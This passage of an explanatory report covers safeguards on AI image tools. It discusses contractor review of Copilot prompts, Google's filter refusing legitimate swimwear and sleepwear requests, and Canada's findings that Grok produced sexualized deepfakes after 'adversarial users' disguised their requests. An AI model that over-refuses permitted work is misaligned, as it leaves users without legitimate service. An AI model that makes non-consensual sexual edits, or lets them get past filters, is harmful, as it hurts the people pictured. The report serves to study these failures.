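Companies also have people review prompts and pictures, though not always to enforce the rules. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents about contractors who review requests to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. At least hundreds of reviewers see some users' prompts and uploaded photos, with faces visible.

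The contractors rate edits by comparing two versions of a picture and choosing the one that looks better, and they are instructed to trust their first impression. Many of the requests are sexual, and one worker described them as "dubiously consensual". The contractors' job doesn't include flagging pictures that should not have been made.

Some of these requests evidently got past any check on the prompt, because the contractors had edited pictures to compare. But Microsoft could have generated some of those pictures for the comparison, so Copilot may not have delivered all of them to users. The documents also don't show how common such requests are. Cox reports that reviewers see them constantly, but a few hundred people could see many of them even if they were a tiny share of Copilot's traffic.

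Human review can also compromise the privacy of people who never used the tool. If a stranger uploads a barista's photo to Copilot and asks for a sexual edit, a contractor may see her face, the request and the result. She didn't accept Microsoft's terms and has no way of finding out that this happened. Cox reports that OpenAI also has thousands of contractors, some of whom read real ChatGPT prompts.

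The work also upsets reviewers. One wrote about recoiling at content that promoted anorexia. Another complained on an internal message board about having to judge which model had best carried out a sexual request. Social media moderators have long faced similar material, but they can remove it.

Better software can reduce the number of images human reviewers have to look at. OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse material flagged 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags.

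If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520, about 374 of them abusive. Assuming the old tool found the same 374, about 37% of its flags were correct, and reviewers would now look at 480 fewer images that weren't abusive. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

### Legitimate requests that filters refuse

OpenAI's 2026 tests contain only prompts meant to break the rules, so a tool that refused every request would get a perfect score. Neither of the 2026 cards reports how often the tools refuse acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes tests for both unsafe pictures and refusals of acceptable requests.

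An older OpenAI tool refused 0.7% of harmless edits in Yang and colleagues' test with everyday photos. At 4 billion images, that rate would mean about 28 million wrong refusals a week.

Average rates also don't show which users are refused most. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a seller of lingerie and sleepwear described using the tool to replace expensive photo shoots until Google's filter began rejecting the pictures. Even when the seller used only text prompts, the filter blocked ordinary words for swimwear and nightwear.

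Another developer in the thread was building a virtual fitting room, where shoppers try on clothes using photos they upload of themselves. It worked for office wear but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear. Adding instructions against sexualized results didn't help.

The seller's text prompts involved no real person, so blocking them protected nobody's consent. The fitting room sends a photo of a real person with a request for swimwear, just as the barista's stranger would. Google can therefore loosen the block on the seller's prompts at little risk, but not the block on the fitting room's requests.

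A third user guessed that the scandal over Grok had made Google more cautious, which is plausible, but the thread contains no evidence for it. Forum complaints come only from people whose requests failed, so they can't show how often the filter is wrong.

### Canada's findings on Grok

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened complaints against X and xAI on January 15, 2026, over their compliance with PIPEDA, the country's privacy law for businesses. His office published its findings on June 11 in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

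The office found two violations. The first concerns consent. The office reasoned that a fake picture of an identifiable woman is still her personal information, because it appears to be about her. Sexualized pictures are sensitive and can do serious harm, and people who post holiday photos don't expect anyone to turn them into sexual images. The office concluded that a company needs a person's express consent to use their photo this way, and X and xAI acknowledged that they had no process for getting it.

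The second violation concerns purpose. Canadian law allows a company to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The office accepted that X and xAI had a legitimate interest in offering an image tool, but not one that makes sexual deepfakes. It concluded that they could have built in stronger safeguards at a comparable cost.

X and xAI argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and that users made the pictures for personal and artistic purposes. The office replied that the companies collect the photos, run the tool and earn money from it. Both sides can be right, since prosecuting a user for an illegal picture doesn't settle whether the company handled the photo lawfully. The companies' argument is weakest for public replies, because xAI operates the account that posted the pictures.

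#### What the companies disclosed

xAI told the office that Grok already had filters on both requests and outputs before the surge. If so, some form of output check existed while Grok was posting millions of sexualized images, and its rules or threshold let them through. xAI also compared images with databases of known child abuse material. Such databases hold digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already found, so they are little use against a picture that Grok has just made.

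The companies blamed "adversarial users" who disguised their requests with innocent-looking words. AI Forensics had found that simple requests were enough, but the companies may have meant the more explicit material.

Neither company had properly assessed the risk. X assessed an older image model and did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not its public account, which it considered just another way to reach the same service. xAI rated the risk that Grok would occasionally generate sexualized deepfakes as "low". The office objected that a picture posted in a public thread affects privacy differently from one that a user receives privately.

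X and xAI said they began responding on December 28, but they didn't introduce their main technical limits until January 8. That gap roughly matches the 11 days covered by CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualized images.

#### The claimed reduction

X told the office in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office pointed out that X hadn't given the original total, and xAI supplied no figures for the separate Grok app.

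The claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If the payment rule had stopped everyone without a subscription, Grok's images would have fallen by nearly four fifths, not half. Perhaps subscribers made more than their share of the prohibited pictures, other users paid or moved to free routes, or X was counting something different.

xAI also said that on January 8, the day the payment rule began, it stopped Grok's public account from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes. This helps explain the sharp fall that AI Forensics found before X's announcement on January 14. xAI said it extended the block to the Grok app and website that day, but reporters still got sexualized edits from them afterwards.

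#### The outcome

The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual independent audits that include statistics and to quarterly reports on how well the measures work. The office declared the complaints well-founded and unresolved. In its news release, it argued that Canadian law should let it impose fines and issue binding orders.

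The office relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, including press reports and the counts by CCDH and AI Forensics. It took no position on the exact number of images. Its conclusions about consent don't depend on those counts, because X and xAI admitted that they don't check whether the person pictured consented.

### Other inquiries and the state lawsuits

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations of X over Grok in January 2026. Both concern, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's image features and acted on them. Opening an investigation isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

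The same caution applies to the lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed against X and SpaceX on November 23, 2026. According to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026), Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok, marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, and falsely told consumers they were protected. Oregon's attorney general makes a similar claim about the mode.

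There is little doubt that the mode exists. PetaPixel described it in August 2025, four months before the surge, and warned that the tool lacked many guardrails (*xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos*, 2025). But a mode for adult content in an app doesn't prove that xAI deliberately weakened the filters on its public account, where most of the reported abuse took place. The states would have a much stronger case if internal messages or records showed that someone decided to remove a safeguard.

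Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law and would have to prove the number of violations at trial. Both states also want the court to require more safeguards.

SpaceXSI, apparently the new name of xAI, replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that people who try to create child sexual abuse material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". The companies took this position in Canada, and it doesn't address the claim that they misled consumers about the safeguards.

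### Measures on the request, the picture and the product

Besides filtering requests and pictures, a company can change who may use the tool, where it works, whose photos it accepts and what happens to the result.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | Prohibited requests in recognizable words | Caught 77.2% of violations in OpenAI's ordinary mode and 47.8% in thinking mode |
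| Check on photo and request together | Harmful edits of ordinary photos | None |
| Check on the finished picture | Innocent wording and accidental violations | Caught 87.3% and 76.9% in the same test |
| Paid access | Casual and anonymous abuse | Changed who used Grok, but X has not separated its effect on abuse |
| Location block | Edits that local law forbids | No rate, but reporters in the UK still obtained edits |
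| Consent of the person pictured | Edits of people who never agreed | None |
| No automatic public posting | Publication under the victim's own post | None |

Requiring a paid subscription deters casual users but not subscribers, and it gives the company a financial interest in keeping the feature that causes the complaints. xAI later extended the requirement to its separate app, where people without a subscription can no longer use the Imagine tab and can make only a limited number of images in ordinary chats.

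A location block restricts users in a particular country, but it doesn't protect people there from users elsewhere. If Grok refuses to undress people for users in Britain, someone in another country can still use it to undress a London barista in a photo, and her friends can see the result. A British user can also get around the block with a VPN. The block is mainly useful for obeying local laws.

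Requiring consent is the only measure that addresses the central wrong in these edits, and it is the hardest to apply. The Canadian office acknowledged that checking consent may be impractical on a social network, but rejected this as an excuse because the companies had chosen to release the tool. X could approximate consent by asking the account that posted a photo for permission before Grok edits it. This wouldn't protect someone who appears in another person's photo, or stop a stranger from uploading a copy.

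Ending automatic public posting would be much simpler. Grok already delivers pictures privately in its app, where other people can see them only if the user shares a link. If the public account did the same, a stranger could still make the edit but would have to choose to post it under their own name. X could have turned off image replies on December 28 without changing anything else in Grok. It limited them to subscribers instead, so nobody knows how much abuse the simpler change would have prevented.
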